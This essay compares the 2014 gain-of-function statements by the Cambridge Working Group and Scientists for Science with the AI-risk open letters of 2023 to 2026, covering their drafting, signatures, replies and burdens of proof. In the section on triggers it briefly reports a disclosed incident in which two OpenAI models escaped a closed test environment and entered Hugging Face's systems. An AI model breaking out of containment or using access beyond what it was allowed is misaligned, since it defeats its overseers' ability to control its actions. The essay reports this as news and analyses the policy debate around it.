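# Gain-of-function scientist coalitions of 2014 and open letters on frontier AI risk: a comparison

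## The two disputes and the statements compared

In July 2014 two groups of scientists published opposing statements about laboratory experiments that can make a virus more dangerous. The Cambridge Working Group (2014) asked for limits on such experiments until someone had weighed the risks against the benefits. Two weeks later Scientists for Science answered that research on dangerous pathogens can continue safely and is essential to medicine.

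A similar dispute over artificial intelligence (AI) began in March 2023, when campaigners published an open letter asking developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Researchers, campaigners and companies have since published further statements, some calling for restraint and others urging governments not to regulate too early. In both disputes, people with relevant expertise considered much the same facts but signed statements that made different recommendations, and governments had to decide whom to believe.

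### Bird flu and gain-of-function research

In its widest sense, gain-of-function research includes any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property, and much of this work is not dangerous. In this dispute, the term means experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, lists the properties at issue as virulence (how ill the microbe makes its host), transmissibility, and host range (which species it can infect).

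The US government used a narrower definition when it suspended funding for some of this work later in 2014. Its pause covered influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe lung diseases. The ethics paper *Gain-of-Function Research* records that the pause applied only to experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make one of these viruses more harmful or more transmissible "in mammals via the respiratory route".

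All these definitions reflect a worry about potential pandemic pathogens, which are agents likely to spread widely among people, cause serious disease and meet little immunity. An agent must have all three traits, and the H5N1 strain of bird flu, as it occurred in nature in the 2000s, had only the last two. It killed more than 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, and hardly anyone had immunity, but it did not pass easily from person to person.

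In 2011 two laboratories, one led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, were looking for genetic markers of viral spread among mammals, so that health agencies could watch for those markers in wild viruses. To find them, the teams made viruses that do not occur in nature and that spread more easily among mammals. When both teams tried to publish, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that could be misused, asked them to hold the papers back while it examined the security implications. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, the board feared that the details would help somebody build a weapon.

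In early 2012 an international group of influenza researchers announced that they would stop their own H5N1 experiments of this kind for 60 days. The halt, which was voluntary throughout, lasted more than eight months before the researchers lifted it in 2013.

In early 2013 the US Department of Health and Human Services introduced a framework for reviewing proposed H5N1 experiments, and in August it extended the framework to H7N9, another bird flu that had begun to kill people in China. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes both steps. Critics were not satisfied, and 56 scientists from more than a dozen countries wrote to the president of the European Commission on 20 December 2013 to ask for a risk-benefit analysis of the whole line of research. In a passage reproduced in *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced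 potential pandemic pathogens*, they also disputed one of its claimed benefits, denying that such experiments help much in evaluating candidate drugs.

### The laboratory incidents of 2014

Until then, US authorities had worried mainly about misuse. Three lapses at US government laboratories, all reported within a few months of 2014, turned attention to accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) shipped live samples of the anthrax bacterium instead of inactivated ones. The CDC also contaminated cultures of a mild bird flu with deadly H5N1. Workers found vials of smallpox virus in the cold room of a Food and Drug Administration laboratory on the National Institutes of Health campus. The vials should have been removed or destroyed 35 years earlier. *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that this discovery drew so much press attention partly because international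 rules allow only two institutions to hold smallpox, the CDC and the Vector Institute in Russia. The White House ordered government laboratories to suspend normal work while officials investigated.

All three incidents were failures in the ordinary handling of existing pathogens, and none involved a gain-of-function experiment. They are good evidence that well-funded laboratories make mistakes, but they are relevant to gain-of-function work only if one also assumes that the same sort of mistake with a newly made virus could start a pandemic.

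The Cambridge Working Group supplied that premise on 14 July 2014. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, had organised the group, and most of its 18 members had met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They opened their statement with the three incidents, then argued that an infection with a newly created, highly transmissible strain could set off an uncontrollable outbreak. New influenza strains, they wrote, have historically infected a quarter or more of the world's population within two years of taking hold. CIDRAP's *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens* names Michael Osterholm as both a member of the group and the director of the Minnesota centre, whose news service he publishes, and readers should keep this in mind when reading its coverage.

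Fouchier and Kawaoka were among the 36 scientists who signed the reply. Scientists for Science argued that the benefits of research on dangerous pathogens are hard to calculate in advance because its results are often unexpected and build up slowly. They wanted society to rely on secure buildings, trained staff and the existing layers of review rather than on limits to the types of experiment. They defended this research in general and did not mention gain-of-function research by name, while the Cambridge Working Group had objected to one small part of the field. The two groups' positions were mostly compatible, but they disagreed about whether that small part should wait.

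### Frontier AI and the letters since 2023

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training is a long and expensive computation that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model performs well on its training data. The trained model can do things that its developers did not plan and cannot fully explain, and much of the argument over risk starts from this fact.

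The frontier model in March 2023 was GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released on the 14th. The range of tasks it could handle startled many specialists at the time, though newer models have since overtaken it. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, is dated 22 March, eight days after the release. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, cited OpenAI's own technical report and early experiments with GPT-4 as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". It described the laboratories as caught in a race to build systems that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. The letter asked for a halt of at least six months, during which developers and outside experts would agree on shared safety rules.

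The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published two months later, is a single sentence that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It does not request any particular measure. The organisers wanted to make it easier for people to voice this fear. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers, among the signers.

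In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further than it had with the pause letter and called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, written for the institute, Hardin (2026) defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signers were asking governments to forbid a kind of AI that did not exist, whereas the pause letter had asked companies to stop something they were about to do.

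Two letters then appeared within a week in July 2026. The first, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concerned open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Fortune (2026) described its backers as a coalition led by the chipmaker Nvidia and by Microsoft. The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. It still opposes a ban, arguing that defenders against cyberattacks also need capable models and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

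Four days later, employees of the leading AI companies published Pacing the Frontier (2026). They were concerned that automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the work of improving AI systems, could make progress too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not yet exist. They asked the US government to help develop those means, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

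Support for the two July letters overlapped too much to treat their signatories as opposing camps. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined the open-weights letter the weekend after its launch, and that Meta had signed from the start. Employees of all three companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed Pacing the Frontier. Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter and published its own position.

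### The seven statements side by side

| Statement and date | Organiser | Addressee | Request | Signers at launch | Signers later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Working Group, 14 July 2014 | Marc Lipsitch, Harvard | None named | Curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there is a quantitative, objective and credible assessment of risks, benefits and safer methods | 18 people | Further "charter members" joined online |
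| Scientists for Science, 28 July 2014 | Paul Duprex, Vincent Racaniello and Sean Whelan, microbiologists | Scientific societies and national academies | Rely on safe facilities instead of limits on types of experiment; hold a meeting under a neutral body | 36 people | 49 within two days |
| Pause letter, dated 22 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | All AI laboratories; governments if the laboratories do not act | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Hundreds of people | 31,810, or over 50,000 by another count |
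| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | None named | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | More than 300 people | Names listed without a total |
| Superintelligence statement, 22 October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | None named | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support | More than 700 or more than 800 people | 134,015 |
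| Open Weights and American AI Leadership, 24 July 2026 | Nvidia and Microsoft | US policymakers | Widen access to computing power, fund shared training resources, avoid premature restrictions on open models | 25 organisations | More than 270 by 3 August 2026 |
| Pacing the Frontier, 28 July 2026 | Employees of AI companies, with two non-profits | US government | Support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development | 1,134 employees | 1,324 by 2 August 2026 |

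The totals are less reliable than their precision suggests. The Future of Life Institute lists 31,810 signatures for the pause letter, and a year after publication its co-founder, Aguirre (2024), put the number at more than 30,000 in *The Pause Letter*. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, who questioned 37 of the signers for an article in Communications of the ACM, wrote that over 50,000 people had quickly signed. The larger figure may count all the names submitted and the smaller one only those the institute accepted, but that is a guess. The organiser's own count is safer to use. The launch figure is vaguer. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, gives only "hundreds" on 29 March, a week after the date on the letter.

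The Los Angeles Times (2023) also reported hundreds of signers for the extinction statement. Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn That Minimizing ‘Risk of Extinction From AI’* gives a more specific figure of 300, but it is a news item from an entertainment outlet and not a strong source.

Sources give different dates for the superintelligence statement. The institute's list of open letters gives 22 September 2025, and its press release now carries a date in March 2026, but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms the date as 22 October. On that day, Space Daily's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), an agency report, counted more than 700 signers, and The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) counted more than 800.

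The 2026 figures differ mostly because people kept signing. Pacing the Frontier had 1,134 signatories on launch day (Stan (2026), *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,171 a day later, according to the organisers' site. On 2 August, the software developer Simon Willison found 1,324 names on that site and 235 on the open-weights letter (Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives more than 270 for the open-weights letter on 3 August.

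A bigger problem is that the numbers count different things. One is for eighteen people who had discussed the matter at a meeting, another is for a list of 270 companies, and the superintelligence statement reached six figures through a web form that anybody can fill in. A signature also does not always mean agreement with the request. Many of the 37 signers in the Communications of the ACM article neither expected nor advocated a pause, but signed because they thought companies were releasing AI models too fast.

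### Grounds for the comparison, and where it strains

The drafters of the pause letter made the comparison themselves. To show that society has halted dangerous technologies before, they listed four examples in a footnote: human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics and gain-of-function research. (The US funding pause of 2014 is a weaker precedent than that list implies, since a government that stops paying for research has not forbidden it.)

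Both disputes also have a precedent in the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where scientists proposed rules for recombinant DNA, then a new way of combining genes from different organisms. The Cambridge Working Group wanted a modern version of the conference. Scientists for Science replied that the situation had changed, because regulators already oversaw research on dangerous pathogens, while recombinant DNA had no such oversight in 1975. The pause letter cites the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of guidelines named after the same place.

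The two disputes also pose a similar problem. Both concern a possible global catastrophe for which direct evidence is thin. In July 2014 nobody could point to a pandemic that had begun with a gain-of-function experiment, and nobody can yet point to an AI disaster on the scale described in the extinction statement. The available evidence came from related incidents, which in 2014 were the lapses involving anthrax, smallpox and bird flu. In July 2026, *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, in The Business Times, reported alongside the news of Pacing the Frontier that a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had just heightened concern about autonomous AI agents. Such events show that controls fail, but experts disagree about how often a failure would lead to a catastrophe.

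The sociologists Edelmann, Moody and Light chose the 2014 dispute for *Disparate foundations of scientists' policy positions on contentious biomedical research* (2017), a study of what drives scientists to take positions where empirical answers are "unavailable or contradictory". That description also fits the AI letters, at least for the largest risks. It fits less well for harms that people can already observe, such as false information, which the pause letter also raised.

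The comparison has serious weaknesses, though, and the most obvious is the difference in funding. Much of the pathogen research took place in universities and institutes that depended on public grants, so the US government could halt much of it by withholding funds. Frontier AI comes from private companies with investors and customers. A government that wants them to stop has no grants to withhold, so it must legislate, bargain or persuade.

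The disputes also differ in scope. The 2014 dispute concerned a handful of viruses and a narrow class of experiments, and the critics could ask whether a safer experiment would yield the same knowledge. The Future of Life Institute tried to present its own request as comparably narrow. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stresses that the institute did not want to halt AI research in general or systems already on the market. This is partly fair, since only a few companies could then train a model more powerful than GPT-4. But those few models supply a whole industry that sells greater capability, so there is no obvious safer experiment that could replace training them.

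The people closest to the work also took different positions in the two disputes. In 2014 the two best-known makers of enhanced bird flu viruses, one of them Fouchier, signed the defence of the research. In AI, the chief executives of leading developers signed the extinction statement, and Anthropic's also signed Pacing the Frontier, while their companies continued to develop the technology. A reader might give less weight to Fouchier's signature because he had an interest in the research he was defending. The same reasoning does not carry over to the executives, because the extinction statement warned about the technology their own companies were building.

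The influenza researchers of 2012 could pause their work by agreeing among themselves. They were few, they knew one another, and a year's delay mainly meant fewer papers. Pacing the Frontier, a statement by employees of AI companies, describes a field in which each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it calls for the mechanisms that would make an agreement to slow down possible.

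## How the statements were drafted, signed and answered

### Triggers and drafting

The Cambridge Working Group opened its argument with the laboratory accidents of 2014. In July of that year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) also told 11 of the NSABB's 23 original members that it no longer needed their services, which helps to explain who joined the group. Avian Flu Diary's *Updating The Cambridge Working Group* (2014), a blog post sympathetic to the group, adds that the board had been idle for two years because the NIH had not asked it to meet. The NIH dropped Arturo Casadevall, Michael Imperiale and Michael Osterholm, among others, and all three were among the 18 signers of the statement that appeared online the next day.

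The dismissals are very unlikely to have caused the statement, which does not mention the board. The signers worked in several US states, Canada and Germany, so their meeting would have taken more than a day to arrange. But the timing meant that scientists who had just lost an official advisory role were now giving their advice in public. Participants wrote the text at the meeting on 14 July, and more than 50 "charter members" added their names over the following two weeks.

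The reply took longer to write. Paul Duprex of Boston University told CIDRAP that it grew out of conversations and emails with Vincent Racaniello of Columbia and Sean Whelan of Harvard. The three had long talked about doing something, but they began writing only within days of the Cambridge statement, about two weeks before they published. Duprex said the Cambridge statement was one of several factors. He and his colleagues believed some people were frightening the public, and saw a choice between staying quiet and explaining what microbiology had achieved. They revised the draft in rounds, with suggestions from Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose own experiments were under attack.

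In notes posted beneath the Scientists for Science text, a reader traced the idea to Racaniello's podcast of 20 July. According to the notes, Racaniello disputed the Cambridge signers' claim that laboratory incidents were happening more than twice a week, and he was content with the existing controls. He would accept a conference, but he expected the Cambridge members to dominate any that they organised. The notes are rough and second-hand, but they fit Duprex's dates and would explain the reply's request for a meeting under a neutral body.

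The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the pause letter. They consulted Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell (a computer scientist who has long warned about uncontrolled AI) and the heads of several non-profits. According to the institute, everyone else saw the letter only when asked to sign it. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) write in *Why They're Worried*, the longer version of their article on the signers, that the institute had collected hundreds of signatures from researchers and people in industry weeks before publication. If so, work on the letter was under way at about the time OpenAI released GPT-4, and the release cannot fully explain the letter.

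Pacing the Frontier also had more than one trigger. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, connects the statement with a security breach that OpenAI had just disclosed, in which two of its models escaped a closed test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. The breach probably made people readier to sign, but the statement does not mention it. Its subject is automated AI research, which Anthropic had already raised in June, when it reported that its Claude models were writing most of the company's new code and warned that the world had no means of pacing such a process. In the same month, the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, called for the leading laboratories to consider a coordinated pause, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks of advanced AI* (2026).

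Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters the day after publication that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's endorsement carries less information than an outsider's would, since the company had helped write the text.

### Checking the names

Checking signatures took little work in 2014, when the first signers were few and many of them knew one another. It was much harder for the pause letter, because anyone could sign online. Somebody shared the letter on social media before the Future of Life Institute was ready to publish it, and the list soon included people who had never signed. The institute wrote that some of these additions were malicious. It then changed its procedure and vouched for the names at the top of the list, but not for all 31,810.

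The Future of Life Institute now describes two levels of checking for signatures on its open letters. Every published name goes through an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. The institute calls a signature "verified" only if it has also been in direct contact with the signer or can link to a public declaration by that person. An email check proves that somebody controls an address, but it is little evidence that the person holds the job or title given on the form.

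The Center for AI Safety was stricter with the extinction statement. It asked signers to confirm through a work email address and published only the names of people above a certain level of standing, reasoning that a selective list would carry more authority. These rules slowed the list's growth. Some people missed the confirmation message, and staff still had to review submissions that passed the email check but looked false.

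Pacing the Frontier's organisers needed to check where signers worked. The launch list had 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones, each listed only as an employee of a particular company. Anonymity protects people whose managers might disapprove, but readers must rely on the organisers' checks for almost a quarter of the list. The organisers knew who was behind at least one pseudonym. An OpenAI employee who posts online as "roon" said that he had signed with his real name and that they had preferred to print the nickname.

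### Specific requests and willing signers

The pause letter specified an addressee, a minimum duration and a threshold (systems more powerful than GPT-4), so a company could tell whether it was complying. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. Two months later all three signed the extinction statement, which committed them to no action. Other things had changed in those two months, so the wording may not account for the whole difference. But an executive who signed the pause letter and kept training such systems would have openly violated their own demand, whereas they could sign the extinction statement and continue without contradicting it.

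A statement can make a specific request and still attract many signatures. The superintelligence statement asks for a prohibition and has by far the most signatures of the seven. Members of the public could sign it without giving anything up. A specific request instead limits who signs, especially among the people who would have to carry it out.

Pacing the Frontier's drafters worded the statement so that an employee could sign it while believing that no slowdown was due yet, or that one might never be. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary in favour of the statement, points to three of their decisions: they separated preparing to slow down from slowing down, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and did not spell out the danger of human extinction.

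Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, thought the drafters had conceded too much to get these signatures. In a clause-by-clause critique that thezvi reproduces, he objects to the opening words "To realize AI's potential" because they present AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care. His strongest point is that a reader may take "address emerging risks" to mean fixing current security failures, while a signer may have in mind machines that displace humanity. Soares wanted the statement to say that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control.

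The blogger agreed that this version was better but still defended leaving it out, because the word "stop" would have put off many signers. He also read the reference to "work already underway" as an attempt to connect the request with existing White House policy, while Soares thought it pretended that the companies had matters under control. The two mostly agree about what the drafters gave up, but disagree about whether a mild sentence signed by over a thousand employees is worth more than a blunt one signed by fewer. That depends on how officials respond. The mild sentence will have been enough if they start building the tools, but it doesn't specify what the signers want if officials ask for exact requests. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI CEOs*, found that it gave little detail about what a framework for pacing would look like.

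The Cambridge statement was more specific because its signers named a class of experiments and the assessment that would have to come first. But they wrote that the experiments should be "curtailed", which can mean stopped or reduced. CIDRAP reported the statement as a call for a halt, while Avian Flu Diary said the aim was not a ban. The signers did not all understand the word the same way either.

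### What a signature shows

Imperiale signed both 2014 statements. He and Casadevall were among the 18 founding members of the Cambridge group, which issued the best-known call to curtail these experiments, but they wrote that neither of them supported a moratorium. Ian Lipkin, a virus researcher at Columbia, also appears on both lists. Avian Flu Diary listed him among the Cambridge charter members on 27 July, and CIDRAP listed him among the later supporters of Scientists for Science on 30 July.

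A scientist could sign both statements without contradiction, believing that most research on dangerous pathogens is safe and that a small part of it needs a closer look before it goes ahead. The signers of the reply also acknowledged that they held "a range of opinions on how risk is best assessed". The two texts conflict somewhat over how well the risks can be measured, since the Cambridge signers asked for a quantitative assessment and their opponents thought accuracy would be hard to achieve. Someone who signed both could still think the assessment worth attempting.

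In July 2026, OpenAI endorsed Pacing the Frontier only days after joining the open-weights letter. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as trying to occupy both sides of the divide. The two requests are compatible in principle, since one concerns access to existing models and the other concerns the speed of automated research, but they could easily conflict in practice. A government that wanted to slow frontier development would have to consider whether freely downloadable models undermined the effort. Neither endorsement shows which commitment OpenAI would give up if they conflicted.

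The best evidence on why people sign comes from Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed the first hundred signers of the pause letter whose addresses were public, and nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, and 37 people took part. They spoke with 21 of them, and the rest filled in a questionnaire of either 20 or 11 questions. The longer questionnaire asked what had made people sign and what outcome they wanted. Both asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on points such as whether the letter reflected the signer's own thoughts, whether a moratorium was necessary, and whether one would happen.

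Most of the 37 had little hope of a pause and did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Some disliked the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, said he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signer admitted not having read the whole letter. Others did want a pause. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of brain science, thought stepping back would be wise, and James Koppel did not consider any system more powerful than GPT-4 safe to build.

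All 37 worried about the speed of AI development, and Struckman and Kupiec group their reasons for speaking publicly by the audience they wanted to reach. Some signers hoped to give developers an excuse for caution, because they blamed competition more than the people building the models. Reiner believed that the letter gave companies cover and that they had probably slowed down a little. Others wanted to reach regulators. Alan Winfield, who works on robot ethics, said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Another group wanted the public to pay attention. These reasons suggest that many signers meant the letter as a warning and cared more about the attention it would attract than about its specific request.

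The sample is small and unrepresentative, as the two students admit. About three-quarters of the people they approached did not contribute, MIT is over-represented, and early signers whom the institute had invited personally may differ from the thousands who found the letter online. The paper was coursework and has not been peer reviewed. Hindsight may also have affected the answers. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May 2023, when the leading companies had clearly not agreed to pause, and a signer who had hoped for a pause in March might by then have preferred to say that he had never expected one. The finding that signers disagreed with parts of the text is more reliable, because they had less reason to invent that.

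Signatories' comments on Pacing the Frontier show a similar spread of opinion. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. His colleague Vie McCoy also signed, but told followers that she did not favour stopping and would fight against a permanent pause. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Their signatures show only that all three agreed the option of a slowdown should exist.

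Readers can also infer little from the signatures about the colleagues who did not sign. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that so much agreement among rival firms was a warning to take seriously. Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi reproduces, divided each company's launch-day signers by its staff count on LinkedIn and got 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google DeepMind, or about 4 percent overall. These are rough estimates, and the Google figure may compare signers from the whole company with the staff of one division. The other 96 percent are not necessarily opponents, since many may not have seen the statement or may have worried about their jobs, but the statement does not represent the view of the companies' workforces.

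### The replies

The virologists' dispute had two sides, and both wanted a meeting. Duprex told CIDRAP that his group would approach the American Society for Microbiology and the National Academy of Sciences about organising one, and said he wanted a reasonable debate rather than a fight.

Critics of the AI statements also disagreed with one another. Some thought the letters exaggerated the technology's capabilities, others that they underrated its benefits, and others that the proposed remedy would give too few people too much power. Answering one objection did not satisfy those who had raised the others.

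The first organised counter-statement came within days of the pause letter. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which they called "stochastic parrots" because the models string words together by probability without reference to meaning. The pause letter cites this paper to support its claim that AI poses profound risks. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (2023), the four rejected the institute's use of their work. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted governments to address harms that were already happening, including companies exploiting workers and taking data without permission, the spread of synthetic media, and the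 concentration of power among a few people, and to make rules on transparency and accountability for the companies responsible.

The Future of Life Institute replied in general terms in its published answers to questions about the letter. It listed discrimination, misinformation, harm to workers and the concentration of economic power among the damage AI already does, and pointed to its own support for European AI legislation. It argued that present and future dangers "are not mutually exclusive challenges". When critics raised the same objection to the extinction statement, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, similarly answered that societies can manage several risks at once.

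That answer is logically sound, but the four critics were making a claim about attention: people who hear about extinction will care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout. This is good evidence that the distraction claim is wrong about public opinion, but the experiments did not test how lawmakers and research funders divide their limited time and money.

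BCS, the British professional body for computing, objected in July 2023 with an open letter denying that AI was an existential threat. The letter, signed by more than 1,300 people, called AI a transformative force for good, provided that people made the right decisions about it. Rashik Parmar, the chief executive of BCS, said the signatures showed that the UK's technology community did not believe in a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords". The signers still wanted regulation, and they hoped that Britain would lead in setting professional and technical standards for people who work on AI.

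The pause letter already contained much of the reply to this. Its drafters looked forward to a long "AI summer" in which humanity would enjoy the technology's benefits, so they agreed that AI could do great good. The signers whom Struckman and Kupiec questioned were all hopeful about some part of the field, and none thought that society could leave AI entirely to the market. Winfield compared AI with aviation, which he believed regulation had made both safe and innovative. The two sides therefore agreed on more than their headlines suggest. They disagreed about whether extinction was a real possibility. One side had more signers and the other had more famous ones, but neither fact is evidence about the risk, and neither the BCS letter nor the one-sentence extinction statement gave an argument for its position.

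Replies came almost daily in late July 2026. Three days after the open-weights letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety testing but not a ban on open models, according to Axios. On 28 July, the day Pacing the Frontier appeared, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta published an essay in The Wall Street Journal. He may not have meant it as a reply to the employees, but journalists immediately contrasted it with their statement. Semafor reported that he was surprised discussion of AI was so full of doom.

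Zuckerberg objected, in a passage quoted by Oreskovic, that if only a few institutions have superintelligence, they will control economics, science and politics, and that this would limit other people's choices even if those institutions had good intentions. Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) summarises his alternative, which is to base safety on a balance of power. He thought wide access to strong models would deal with many dangers, including cyberattacks, much as open-source software lets many people find and repair faults. He made an exception for biological risks, where he accepted that governments and other institutions should coordinate.

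Several signers addressed the worry about power when explaining why they signed, though they were not replying to Zuckerberg. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that democratic processes should determine the pace of progress, and that by default competition rewards whoever accepts the most risk. McCoy hoped for a world with many centres of power and saw coordination as a way to reach it. These answers only partly address Zuckerberg's concern, because a government able to slow every frontier developer would hold considerable power over the technology, and the statement does not specify who would restrain that government. Zuckerberg, whose own chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the statement, left the employees' main fear largely unanswered. Wide access may help people defend themselves against one another, but it is less clear how it would help if AI systems improved faster than anyone could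 follow.

By September critics had a new argument, made in reply to an essay in which Amodei called for pacing the frontier. David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down by themselves, since they were the ones setting the pace. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reports that he suspected the companies feared lawsuits and wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. Later that month, Zuckerberg also said that firms could pause over safety concerns, and that demand would push them to make their products safe, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

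The July signers had anticipated this argument, writing that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Sacks's challenge is still a fair test of sincerity, because a company that believes its next model is dangerous can decline to build it whatever its rivals do. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, partly agreed that companies need not wait for Washington. In his July comment on Pacing the Frontier, he wanted laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government became involved. Sacks thought China very unlikely to join a global agreement. That would undermine the signers' plan, but it would also mean that restraint by two American companies might achieve little.

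### Experiments on conflicting experts

Non-specialists who see two opposing statements may conclude mainly that the experts disagree. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, studied the effect of this impression on a different subject, the claimed link between vaccines and autism. They randomly assigned 327 participants to read one of four news articles, which gave claims for and against a link, only claims against it, only claims for it, or information on an unrelated topic. Readers of the two-sided article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that medical experts were divided. The belief that experts were divided accounted statistically for their lower certainty.

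Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed all participants a full count of how many experts on a panel supported each side of an issue. Some participants also read a comment from one expert on each side. Even though they had also seen the count, these readers perceived less agreement among the experts in general, and they distinguished less clearly between issues on which the panel nearly agreed and issues on which it was split. Even where agreement was strong, they were less likely to think there was enough of it to guide government policy.

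Readers of the rival letters were in a worse position than Koehler's participants because they had no count of how a panel of experts was divided. They had only lists of volunteers, whom organisers had recruited in different ways and who had signed different statements. News coverage that gives each letter one paragraph could easily suggest an even split among specialists when the real proportions were unknown. Experts really were divided on gain-of-function research and AI risk, unlike on vaccines, so readers are more likely to misjudge the size or subject of the division, for example by supposing that everyone who signed the Cambridge statement wanted a moratorium.

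## Where each statement puts the burden of proof

People who agree about the evidence on a risky experiment can still disagree about what should happen while that evidence is incomplete. A burden of proof is the rule for that period, and it has four parts: a default, which is what people may do until somebody meets the burden; a standard of evidence; a judge who decides whether the evidence is good enough; and a condition that ends any restriction. With a new medicine, the default is that a company may not sell it. The standard of evidence is clinical trials showing that the drug is safe and works. A regulator judges the trials, and its approval ends the restriction.

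Most of the seven statements leave at least one of the four parts unspecified. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, the October 2025 call for a prohibition, came closest to specifying all four, and the extinction statement specified none.

| Statement | Default | Evidence required | Who judges | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Working Group | Curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens | An assessment of risks, benefits and ways to reduce the risk, with a comparison against safer experiments | Not named; a process like Asilomar as a possible start | Completion of the assessment |
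| Scientists for Science | Research continues under existing rules | Risk assessments of particular experiments | Peer reviewers, funding agencies and safety committees | No new restriction |
| Pause letter | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Justified confidence that effects will be positive and risks manageable | Developers and independent experts write safety rules; outside experts audit them | The passing of at least six months |
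| Extinction statement | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No restriction |
| Superintelligence statement | Prohibit development | Agreement that development will be safe and controllable | Scientists and the public | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support, at a minimum |
| Open-weights letter | Developers may release model weights | "Real and demonstrated harms" | US policymakers, by implication | No restriction |
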